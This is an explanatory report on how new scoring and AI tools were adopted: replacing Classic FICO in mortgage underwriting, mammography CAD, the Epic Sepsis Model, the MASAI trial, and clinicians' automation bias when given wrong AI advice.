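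Lenders who sold their loans had little reason to care whether the default models were right. The investors who bought the loans did care, and they depended on the rating agencies. Top-rated securities were protected by other investors, who agreed to take the first losses. If the agencies had foreseen the defaults that the default model missed, they should have required more of this protection for the pools of loans where the model later made its largest errors. Rajan and colleagues found at best a weak relationship between the amount of protection and the size of the errors. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac relied on the same ratings. According to Poon, when the crisis began they held about $170 billion of private subprime securities backed by loans they would never have accepted under their own rules. Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60%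 in November 2007, four months after the value of top-rated subprime securities had begun to collapse.

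## Replacing the Classic FICO score, 2018–2026

After the crisis, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept requiring a FICO score, where one existed, for every loan they bought. The scores came from older models now known as Classic FICO, with one version for each of the national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, which collect people's borrowing records. In October 2022, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator approved two newer models that it considered more accurate. But lenders could not use either one for loans sold to the two companies until April 2026, and Classic FICO is not due to be retired until September 2028.

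### How a new score wins approval

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and has had legal control of them since September 2008. In 2015 it began asking them to study alternatives to Classic FICO, and it planned to decide in 2018. That May, Congress passed the Credit Score Competition Act as part of a larger law. Under the act, any credit score the companies required had to come from a model they had validated. According to the FHFA Office of Inspector General's report *FHFA's Analysis of Credit Score Models Was Consistent with Applicable Requirements* (2024), a model had to be accurate and reliable, be consistent with the companies' safe operation, and have a historical record of predicting defaults and other credit behaviour.

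The last condition favoured Classic FICO. A new model might have a record on credit cards or car loans, but it had no record of use on mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought, because they accepted only Classic FICO.

FHFA's *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2019) set out a four-phase process. The companies invite applications from developers and check that each is complete. They then use mortgages they have bought to test how well the score separates borrowers who default from those who pay. Finally, they assess how the score would affect fair lending, competition in the industry, and their own pricing and risk management. FHFA makes the final decision. The rule allowed a faster review of Classic FICO, which FHFA expected to pass "based on its history of use". But FHFA acknowledged that approving only the existing model would defeat the purpose of the law.

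Developers submitted five models. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both recommended approving only FICO 10T, a newer model from FICO, according to government records that the Housing Policy Council, a trade group, published in early 2026 and that National Mortgage News covered in *Calls to rethink FHFA credit changes grow with FOIA reveals*. FHFA overruled both companies and also approved VantageScore 4.0, from a company that the three credit bureaus own.

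FICO says the records confirm that its model "won the competition". But redactions hide almost all of the companies' analysis, and accuracy may not have been the deciding factor. The inspector general found that FHFA staff had considered the operational risk of moving to several models at once, which would have been a reason to reject VantageScore even if it predicted defaults equally well. According to FHFA, both models exceeded its thresholds for accuracy, reliability and integrity.

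The table gives the main dates. Those for the 2028 plans come from *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026), and the rest come from FHFA's *Credit Scores*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | Congress requires the companies to validate any credit score model they use |
| August 2019 | FHFA publishes its rule for validating models |
| November 2020 | FHFA approves Classic FICO for continued use |
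| October 2022 | FHFA approves FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, and plans to require both scores on every loan |
| January 2025 | FHFA drops its deadline of late 2025 without setting a new one |
| July 2025 | FHFA announces that lenders may choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 |
| April 2026 | The companies begin accepting VantageScore 4.0 from a limited group of lenders |
| 9 September 2026 | The companies open VantageScore 4.0 to all their approved lenders |
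| 30 September 2026 | The companies align their upfront fees for the two scores |
| September 2028 (target) | The companies open FICO 10T to all lenders and retire Classic FICO |

### Why approval did not lead to use

In 2019 FHFA expected the industry to need up to 24 months to switch to a new model after the agency approved it. VantageScore took 42 months to reach even a limited group of lenders, and FICO 10T will take almost six years if it meets its target.

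One reason was that so much software depended on the score. The companies use it to assess applications, set prices, describe loans to investors and arrange deals in which investors take on some of the default risk, and the systems for each of these tasks had to change. FHFA's staff expected "significant" effects on the systems for buying mortgages and reporting to investors.

Contract terms made it hard to test whether a new credit score was better than Classic FICO. In the Mortgage Bankers Association's *Release of Historical Credit Score Data* (2024), a letter to FHFA, five trade groups pointed out that Classic FICO scores were available only in data files whose terms of use prohibited developing, analysing or calibrating models. The groups asked for a legal waiver or a separate database.

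Investors also needed to compare loans. If one pool of mortgages has an average Classic FICO score of 740 and another has an average VantageScore of 740, an investor can't tell which is riskier without knowing how the two scales correspond. The trade groups called the ability to translate between scores essential to market acceptance. In June 2026, two months after the limited rollout began, *Securitized market stepping up preparations for new scores* (Sinnock, 2026) described efforts to draw up comparisons with Classic FICO, or rating policies to use until more data arrived.

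Pricing was another obstacle. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge an upfront fee that depends partly on the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, and lenders look it up in a table. A table designed for one score may give the wrong fee for another. After FHFA announced that lenders could choose which score to use, a spokesman for a lenders' trade group told Inman (2025) that lenders still could not submit loans with a VantageScore until the two companies published new tables.

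None of these obstacles depended on whether Classic FICO was the better predictor. The economist Brian Arthur modelled this kind of situation in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, people choose one after another between two technologies, and each becomes more valuable as more people use it. One may gain an early lead by chance. If the lead grows large enough, everyone after that chooses the leader, including those who would otherwise have preferred its rival. Economists call this path dependence, because the outcome depends on the order of early events as well as the quality of the technologies.

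A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could apply to mortgages. Suppose a new score predicts defaults well enough to save a lender $30 per loan, and that using the same score as the whole market is worth another $100 per loan because software and investors can handle it easily. If a share *s* of the market uses the new score, the new score is worth 30 + 100*s* dollars per loan to a lender and the old score is worth 100(1 − *s*). Switching pays only if *s* is above 35%. The first lender to switch would lose $70 per loan, even though every lender would gain $30 per loan if they all switched together.

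Real lenders had even less freedom, because the companies would not buy loans without a Classic FICO score. But that requirement also meant that FHFA could switch the whole market to a new score at once, which no single lender could do.

Lock-in of this kind can warrant heavy reliance on a less accurate system for a time. If converting everyone's software and contracts would cost the equivalent of $40 per loan, it would be better to keep the old score and give up the $30. But the conversion cost is not evidence that the old score predicts well.

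### A record for loans it never scored

A credit score is a formula, so analysts can test VantageScore by applying it to old credit files and comparing the results with the borrowers' later repayments. If they could test it only on newly approved loans, its record would have started in April 2026, and lenders would have had to wait until 2028 to see two years of repayments.

According to FHFA, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published VantageScore 4.0 scores in July 2024 for tens of millions of loans they had bought since April 2013. VantageScore therefore had about a decade of mortgage outcomes before the companies accepted any loans scored with it. They published equivalent data for FICO 10T in July 2026, covering loans bought up to September 2025. This release required an agreement with FICO, which came only in December 2025. National Mortgage Professional's *Inclusive Credit Scoring Nears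 Reality After FICO, FHFA Strike Agreement* (2025) describes the missing data as a major obstacle that had stalled the change.

This record leaves out the mortgage crisis because both new models use trended data, which show how a borrower's balances have changed over time, and not all three bureaus have reliable trended data from before April 2013. The trade groups wanted data going back to 2003, arguing that house prices had mostly risen and unemployment had fallen in the years the release would cover. Classic FICO's longer record includes the crisis, but Rajan and colleagues found that default models using FICO scores performed badly during it.

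The old score also influenced which loans are in the data. Suppose Classic FICO and VantageScore are equally accurate, and lenders refuse everyone with a Classic FICO score below 620. The remaining borrowers include some with very low VantageScores but none with very low Classic FICO scores. VantageScore will then tend to look better at predicting default, because more of its low scores can be checked against what borrowers did. FICO, which has an interest in the result, warns analysts about truncation effects in the historical data.

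The method of comparison can matter just as much. VantageScore claimed that its model had predicted up to 49% more defaults than Classic FICO in the run-up to the pandemic. According to an opinion article in National Mortgage News, the AEI Housing Center found that VantageScore had compared its own model's average score across the three bureaus with the single Classic FICO score that mortgage companies use, usually the middle of the three. Averaging cancels out some of the random errors. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average has about a quarter less variance than the middle score. VantageScore's model could therefore have come out ahead even if the two models had been identical.

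VantageScore (2025) claimed a smaller advantage on the ten-year dataset, with 11.2% more defaults predicted. A reply to the AEI criticism, also in National Mortgage News, cites analyses by JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and others that favoured VantageScore 4.0 over Classic FICO. FHFA says both newer models are "more predictive of default risk" than the old one. They probably are, but the size of the improvement is uncertain and may be modest. Classic FICO still distinguishes safer borrowers from riskier ones, so the case for replacing it is that better models exist.

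### Choosing the more flattering score

FHFA's 2022 plan required lenders to submit both new scores with every loan. According to the released records, this would prevent adverse selection "because lenders will not be able to choose". Adverse selection here means that lenders submit whichever score makes a loan look safer, and the companies then charge too little for the risk.

This can happen even if both scores are right on average. Suppose a borrower's correct score is 680, and each of two scores is equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 points too low, independently of the other. The higher score is then 700 in three cases out of four and 660 in the fourth, for an average of 690. A lender that always submits the higher score therefore overstates the borrower's creditworthiness by an average of 10 points without falsifying anything.

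In July 2025 Bill Pulte, FHFA's new director, reversed the policy on choice in a 121-character post on X, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bill Pulte's Move to Fix Credit Scores Risks Hurting Homebuyers* (2025). FHFA argues that choice will increase competition and lower costs. The scores can differ widely. In *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026), an executive at United Wholesale Mortgage said that many borrowers with a FICO score of around 642 had a VantageScore of 708, which could save them thousands of dollars in fees. VantageScore may be more accurate in such a case. But a loan originator in the same article said that people with long credit histories often score lower on VantageScore, and a lender can submit Classic FICO scores for them.

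Lenders must use the same model for all the borrowers on a loan, but they can choose a different model for the next loan. Aligning the fees doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the example, the two scores are already aligned on average, and choosing between them still adds ten points. The companies could raise fees for everyone to cover the resulting losses, but borrowers whose two scores agree would then help pay for the advantage others gain.

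There was a reasonable case for moving slowly, since investors wanted stable, comparable numbers and the companies needed time to work out how to price loans when lenders could choose the score. But these were better reasons for a careful transition than for keeping Classic FICO as the only option. The plan to require both new scores would have prevented lenders from submitting scores selectively, though at a higher cost per loan.

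### How quickly lenders took up the alternative

Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* reports that 37% of the conventional applications created in its underwriting software in September 2026 included a VantageScore. National Mortgage Professional's *FHFA Opens VantageScore To All GSE Lenders, Eyes Credit Report Overhaul* (2026) reports VantageScore's claim that lenders used its score alone for more than 9% of the mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac securitised from May to August.

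The 37% figure counts applications to Fannie Mae's system. It overstates how often VantageScore determined the terms of a loan, because some applications never become loans and an application can include a VantageScore even if the lender ends up using Classic FICO. The 9% figure counts completed loans at both companies. It probably understates VantageScore's use by the autumn, because it covers months when only a limited group of lenders, eventually 50, could take part, and many of those loans must have begun as applications even earlier.

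Even so, this was a rapid change after almost 30 years with a single model. It suggests that the companies' requirement, rather than lenders' faith in Classic FICO, had been keeping rivals out. But it does not show that lenders trust VantageScore more, since some may order it because it is cheap and occasionally gets the borrower a lower fee. Equifax and TransUnion cut the price of a VantageScore for mortgages to about $1 in 2026. The FICO fee was about $4.95 in 2025, up from about $0.60 in 2018, according to the National Mortgage News article on the AEI analysis.

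FICO and the credit bureaus both have a financial stake in which scores lenders may use. FICO collected a fee on almost every mortgage while its model was the only one allowed, and it now opposes lender choice. The bureaus own VantageScore and also sell the credit records that both companies' models need. FHFA had proposed barring score developers that shared an owner with a supplier of consumer data, but it dropped the ban from the 2019 rule and told Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to consider the effects on competition instead. In *New Model Will Improve Accuracy and Reduce Impact of Paid Collection Items*, the National Consumer Law Center welcomed the 2022 plan to require both scores because it feared that lender choice would let the bureaus drive FICO out of the market, which would replace one dominant score with another.

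In November 2026 FHFA set out a schedule for FICO 10T. Baynes reports that a pilot should begin in December 2027, followed by a limited rollout in April 2028 and access for all lenders that September, though FHFA says the dates may change. Lenders will then choose between FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. Finkelstein (2026) reported in *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T* that VantageScore 5.0 was released in July 2026, six weeks before all lenders could use version 4.0.

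## Mammography software and a sepsis alarm that spread before they were shown to work

Mortgage lenders had to wait years for approval, software changes and new pricing tables before they could use a more accurate credit score. In American medicine, software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms became standard within a decade, although nobody had shown that it helped patients. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, spread even more easily. Clinics could charge a fee each time they used the mammography software, and the sepsis alarm came with a records system that many hospitals already had.

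### Marks on a mammogram

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammograms, the ImageChecker M1000, in 1998. According to *Expanding Horizons*, a laser scanner digitised each film. One algorithm then searched the image for groups of at least three bright spots, which can be calcium deposits, and another searched for larger objects with lines radiating from the centre. The developers had trained the system on only several hundred cases. A radiologist reviewed the areas it marked and decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

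The approval followed promising results on test sets, which are collections of mammograms with known diagnoses. Test sets contain a much higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does, so they understate how many false alarms occur for each cancer found. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, which was not an approval study, illustrates the problem. In it, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom had developed cancer after a screening that found nothing wrong. With CAD, the radiologists identified 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2% without it, but they also called back 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%.

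In that test set, CAD produced about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. In ordinary screening, roughly five women in 1,000 have cancer. If CAD raised the detection and false-alarm rates there by the same number of percentage points, it would produce about 140 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

### A fee for each use

Three years after the approval, radiologists were using CAD on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began paying extra for CAD in 2001 and raised the payment in 2002. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* attributes the higher payment to a shortage of radiologists caused by low fees for reading mammograms.

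In a 2014 letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis, and several colleagues reported that the share of Medicare screening mammograms using computer-aided detection (CAD) rose from 3.5% in 2001 to 79.7% in 2009. The ASCO Post summarises the letter in *Effect of Computer-Aided Detection in Mammography Screening on Cost and DCIS Diagnosis*. By 2016, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, more than 92% of American facilities that offered digital mammography had a CAD system.

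A fee for each use rewards a clinic whether or not the software finds anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a CAD system costs $50,000 a year and insurers pay an extra $10 per mammogram. Any clinic that reads more than 5,000 mammograms a year will make money from the system, regardless of its accuracy.

The fee was probably the main cause of the growth, since use was low for three years without it and then rose rapidly. But no comparable group of clinics went without the fee, and other changes also helped. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* mentions encouraging early trials and the move from film to digital mammography, which made CAD easier to install. The World Endoscopy Organization's *Benefits and challenges in implementation of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* cites the mammography case as evidence that payment drives adoption, and repeats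 economists' warning that paying for each use of AI can lead to overuse.

### What happened to accuracy

In 2007, when most Medicare mammograms already involved CAD, Fenton and colleagues published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states, covering 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities started using CAD during that time, so the researchers could compare those facilities' results before and after.

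| Result at the seven facilities | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer whom radiologists flagged (sensitivity) | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Women without cancer whom radiologists cleared (specificity) | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| Ductal carcinomas in situ found per 1,000 mammograms | 1.17 | 1.57 |

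The lower specificity and the extra biopsies were clear effects, but the changes in sensitivity and in the two kinds of cancer found could have been chance, because only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) consists of abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some cases would never cause harm, so finding more of them does not always help patients.

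A radiologist who becomes more cautious will call back more women both with and without cancer. To separate caution from skill, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer looks more suspicious to the radiologist than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Across all 43 facilities, after adjusting for differences among patients and among radiologists, Fenton and colleagues estimated an AUC of 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it.

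The facilities that bought CAD may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. Before they bought it, their specificity (the share of women without cancer whom they cleared) was slightly higher than at the other facilities, so some of the later decline could be a return to normal. But their specificity then fell below that of the facilities without CAD, which a return to normal would not explain.

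Radiologists may also have needed more practice. Ferris Hall, who wrote an editorial on the study, told reporters that learning to use CAD takes several years, according to California Healthline. Fenton and colleagues found no sign that CAD's effects changed with time, and leaving out each facility's first three months made little difference. But the facilities had used CAD for an average of only 18 months, so the study could not rule out a later improvement.

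A much larger study led by Constance Lehman was better placed to detect an effect. It covered 625,625 examinations of 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009, when CAD was common and mammography was becoming digital. Imaging Technology News (2015) reported that CAD did not improve performance on any measure. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way.

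Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Comparing the radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill between CAD users and non-users, but not differences between the clinics or years in which each radiologist worked with and without it. The estimate was also imprecise. After adjustment, CAD reduced the odds of catching a cancer by between 3% and 71%, so the true effect might be very small.

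If the effect is real, radiologists may have treated unmarked mammograms as safe, which would be an error of omission. This is plausible because wrong AI advice has misled radiologists in experiments, but Lehman's data cannot show what the radiologists were thinking.

### The case for CAD, and the end of the fee

Some evidence was more favourable. In a 2013 study of women on Medicare, Fenton and colleagues found that CAD was associated with more DCIS diagnoses and with finding some invasive cancers at an earlier stage. The ASCO Post presented this as a benefit, but one that came with more unnecessary tests. However, a study by Killelea and colleagues, which the same outlet covered in *Increases Seen in Use of Digital Mammography and Related Screening Costs*, found that CAD use and screening costs both grew between 2001–2002 and 2008–2009, with no significant rise in the detection of early-stage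 tumours.

The best result for CAD came from Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram. According to *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*, a large clinical trial found that one reader with CAD performed about as well as two readers. This result implies that CAD can help a lone reader, at least under trial conditions, which conflicts with the American findings. The British readers may have been better at dismissing false marks, or more careful because they were in a trial.

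*Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* reports that replacing the second reader with CAD would still have cost the British health service an extra £227 to £590 per 1,000 women, depending on the size of the screening unit.

In the United States, CAD cost Medicare about $279 million over nine years, according to the 2014 letter. This consisted of $163 million in fees for the software, $54 million for follow-up tests and $62 million for DCIS treatment. The researchers estimated that 4,612 additional women had received DCIS treatment because of CAD, but they did not know how many of them benefited.

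Lehman estimated that CAD cost the United States more than $400 million a year. In an editorial on Lehman's study, Fenton argued that Medicare should stop paying for it. In January 2017 Medicare ended the separate fee and included CAD in the payment for the mammogram. Clinics then received the same amount whether or not they used the software, so they had less reason to buy a new system, but those that already had one gained nothing by switching it off.

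### An alarm inside the records system

Epic Systems sells patient records software to hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Hospitals that already had Epic's records system could use the model without finding another supplier or connecting another company's software to their data. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

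The first large independent test came from the University of Michigan in 2021. Andrew Wong and colleagues applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. With an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, but caught only a third of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709. Flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught about 18% of the cases. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

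Staff had already noticed many of these patients. Of the 2,552 patients, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly. That is one overlooked patient for every 38 it flagged.

The Michigan study found an AUC of 0.63 for the model, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which are a poor guide to when a patient became ill. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it and that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

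Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms but would also have made the model miss more than two-thirds of sepsis cases. Another evaluation, which TechTarget covered, found the same trade-off and found that higher thresholds made late detection worse. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so tuning the threshold could not have closed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures.

Other hospitals obtained very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the original model. Researchers at Northwell Health who reviewed studies of Epic's prediction tools found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, according to TechTarget.

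Part of the variation comes from the model's inputs. The original version counted antibiotic orders among its predictors, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Kamran and colleagues that counted only the scores from before treatment began. The AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. In that study, the model's apparent skill had come from detecting treatment that doctors had already started.

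One study does suggest that the original model helped patients. Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on it. Dutta and colleagues caution that the study identified sepsis from billing codes. If the new alerts made staff more likely to diagnose mild cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients would fall even if nobody's treatment improved. For example, if 20 of 100 patients die, the death rate is 20%, but adding 50 patients with mild sepsis who all survive lowers it to 13%.

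### A better version that many hospitals have not installed

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each health system trains it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems on 227,091 hospital visits. To make the results comparable, they set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

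| Health system | AUC | Threshold score needed | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts for each case that began within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The new version was better than the original at every site. With the original, 7% to 14% of flagged patients developed sepsis. But a hospital cannot rely on another hospital's record. For example, if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. The analysis also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

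The model's own alerts may have improved its results. Researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, so an alert that led a doctor to place those orders could then count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but consider a large effect unlikely, because the rate of sepsis did not change and all four systems were already using alerts from the old version.

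Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, avoided the problem by testing the new version on nearly 200,000 visits, without showing clinicians the scores, before deciding whether to use it. Dutta and colleagues found AUCs between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. With the definition used to train the model, and the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, the model caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all visits. About one in nine flagged visits involved sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspected sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

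Many organisations have kept the older version. Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 125 healthcare organisations were using it in May 2025, compared with 78 using the new one. Wong and colleagues report that by August the new version had reached 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The work of upgrading favours the old version, since a hospital has to match its data to the new model's inputs and retrain it. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 past visits for the retraining.

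### Hospitals that adopt and staff who ignore

A hospital's decision to install an alarm is weak evidence that its staff act on the alerts. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies of a much older kind of alert, which warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

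Radiologists similarly dismissed nearly all of CAD's marks, but the few they followed were enough to raise the number of biopsies by a fifth. Fenton and colleagues noted in 2007 that the software placed up to four marks on an average screening mammogram, and that radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark on a real cancer. After the seven facilities adopted CAD, the share of women called back rose only from 10.1% to 13.2%, or about three extra women in every 100. If CAD made two to four marks per woman, only one or two marks in 100 led to an extra recall.

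Adoption can rise while deference falls. Suppose 10% of hospitals have a sepsis alarm and their staff act on half of its alerts. Later, 80% of hospitals have one, but staff are so tired of false alarms that they act on only 5% of alerts. If hospitals are the same size and get alerts at the same rate, adoption has risen eightfold, while the total number of alerts that staff act on has fallen by a fifth.

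Alerts can be worth checking even when most of them are false. If checking a flagged patient took five minutes, staff would spend about three hours for each overlooked case of sepsis they found, based on figures from Michigan's 2021 study. That could be worthwhile, since Dutta and colleagues cite evidence that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in deaths. It would be less so if the alerts arrived too late, the same patient kept triggering them, or staff had more useful work to do in those three hours.

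Like any follow rate, the share of alerts followed by an antibiotic order includes cases where doctors would have ordered antibiotics anyway. A silent trial, which records alerts but hides them from doctors, can correct for this. Suppose doctors order antibiotics within an hour of 20% of hidden alerts and 23% of visible ones. If the patients are similar, the alerts are changing decisions in about 3% of cases, rather than the 23% counted in a simple log.

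Hospitals do sometimes withdraw an alarm. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020 because COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients and the model was producing too many spurious alerts. The decline was easy to notice because it produced extra alarms. If the model had started missing more cases instead, staff would have had more trouble noticing, since a missed case triggers no alert.

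### Mammography AI in a randomised trial

Researchers have tested some newer mammography AI much more rigorously than CAD. MASAI, a Swedish trial led by the radiologist Kristina Lång, randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

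Lång's team published the trial's main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, after following the women for two years to find cancers that the screening had missed.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
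| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial mainly tested whether AI would lead to more cancers appearing between screenings. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore met the standard, though the trial did not prove that it reduces these cancers. AI-supported screening also found more cancers at screening, with 44% fewer readings. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, whereas the extra cancers associated with CAD in the American studies were mostly DCIS.

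Because the trial assigned women at random, differences between clinics or patients are unlikely to explain its results, though they might explain those of the CAD studies. The trial also tested the AI as it would be used in practice, including the decision to let a single radiologist read most mammograms. But it does not show that the same software would help an American clinic where one radiologist already reads each mammogram, since there would be no second reading to save and the AI would have to be compared with one reading instead of two.

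The MASAI trial recruited women for about 20 months. During that time, radiologists reading alone still caught enough cancers in the mammograms the AI had scored as low-risk for the system to work. The trial cannot show whether the same radiologists would look as carefully after five years of low scores that were nearly always right.

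## Doctors who work with AI: wrong advice, unaided skill and liability

The MASAI trial could not show how years of reliable scores affect a radiologist's attention. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied a similar question in a single experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The suggestions were right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

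| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions and chose the right category in about a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. They could have got both figures by accepting four in five suggestions, whether right or wrong, although some may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then picked another wrong category. The very experienced radiologists were better at telling good suggestions from bad. Since 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, the rates in the table imply an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced group and 71% for the very experienced group, compared with 70% for someone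 who accepted every suggestion.

Some early deference was reasonable. After ten correct suggestions, a person who began with a uniform prior should give the next one a 92% chance of being right. But the experiment cannot show that the good start made the radiologists more trusting, because all of them had it. A second group given wrong suggestions from the beginning would have tested this. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that average reading times fell during the session. Growing trust or growing familiarity with the software could explain the drop.

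The researchers also invented the AI's suggestions, and a hospital would probably notice an AI that was wrong 30% of the time. Diagnostic Imaging reports that they did not compare these results with the same radiologists' performance without AI, so nobody knows how many of the mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged anyway.

An eye-tracking study may help explain how such errors happen. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI missed the cancer, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% and they looked at those cases less. The American studies of older mammography software had raised the possibility that radiologists treat unmarked images as safe, but did not record where they looked.

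### Faulty advice from language models

A language model's suggestions come with reasons, which a trained doctor might be expected to check. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had just completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. A randomly chosen half of the doctors got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

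Doctors offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Since the advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases, the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors in both groups consulted the advice, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

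The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether faulty advice left doctors worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline, and correct ones made an accurate decision far more likely.

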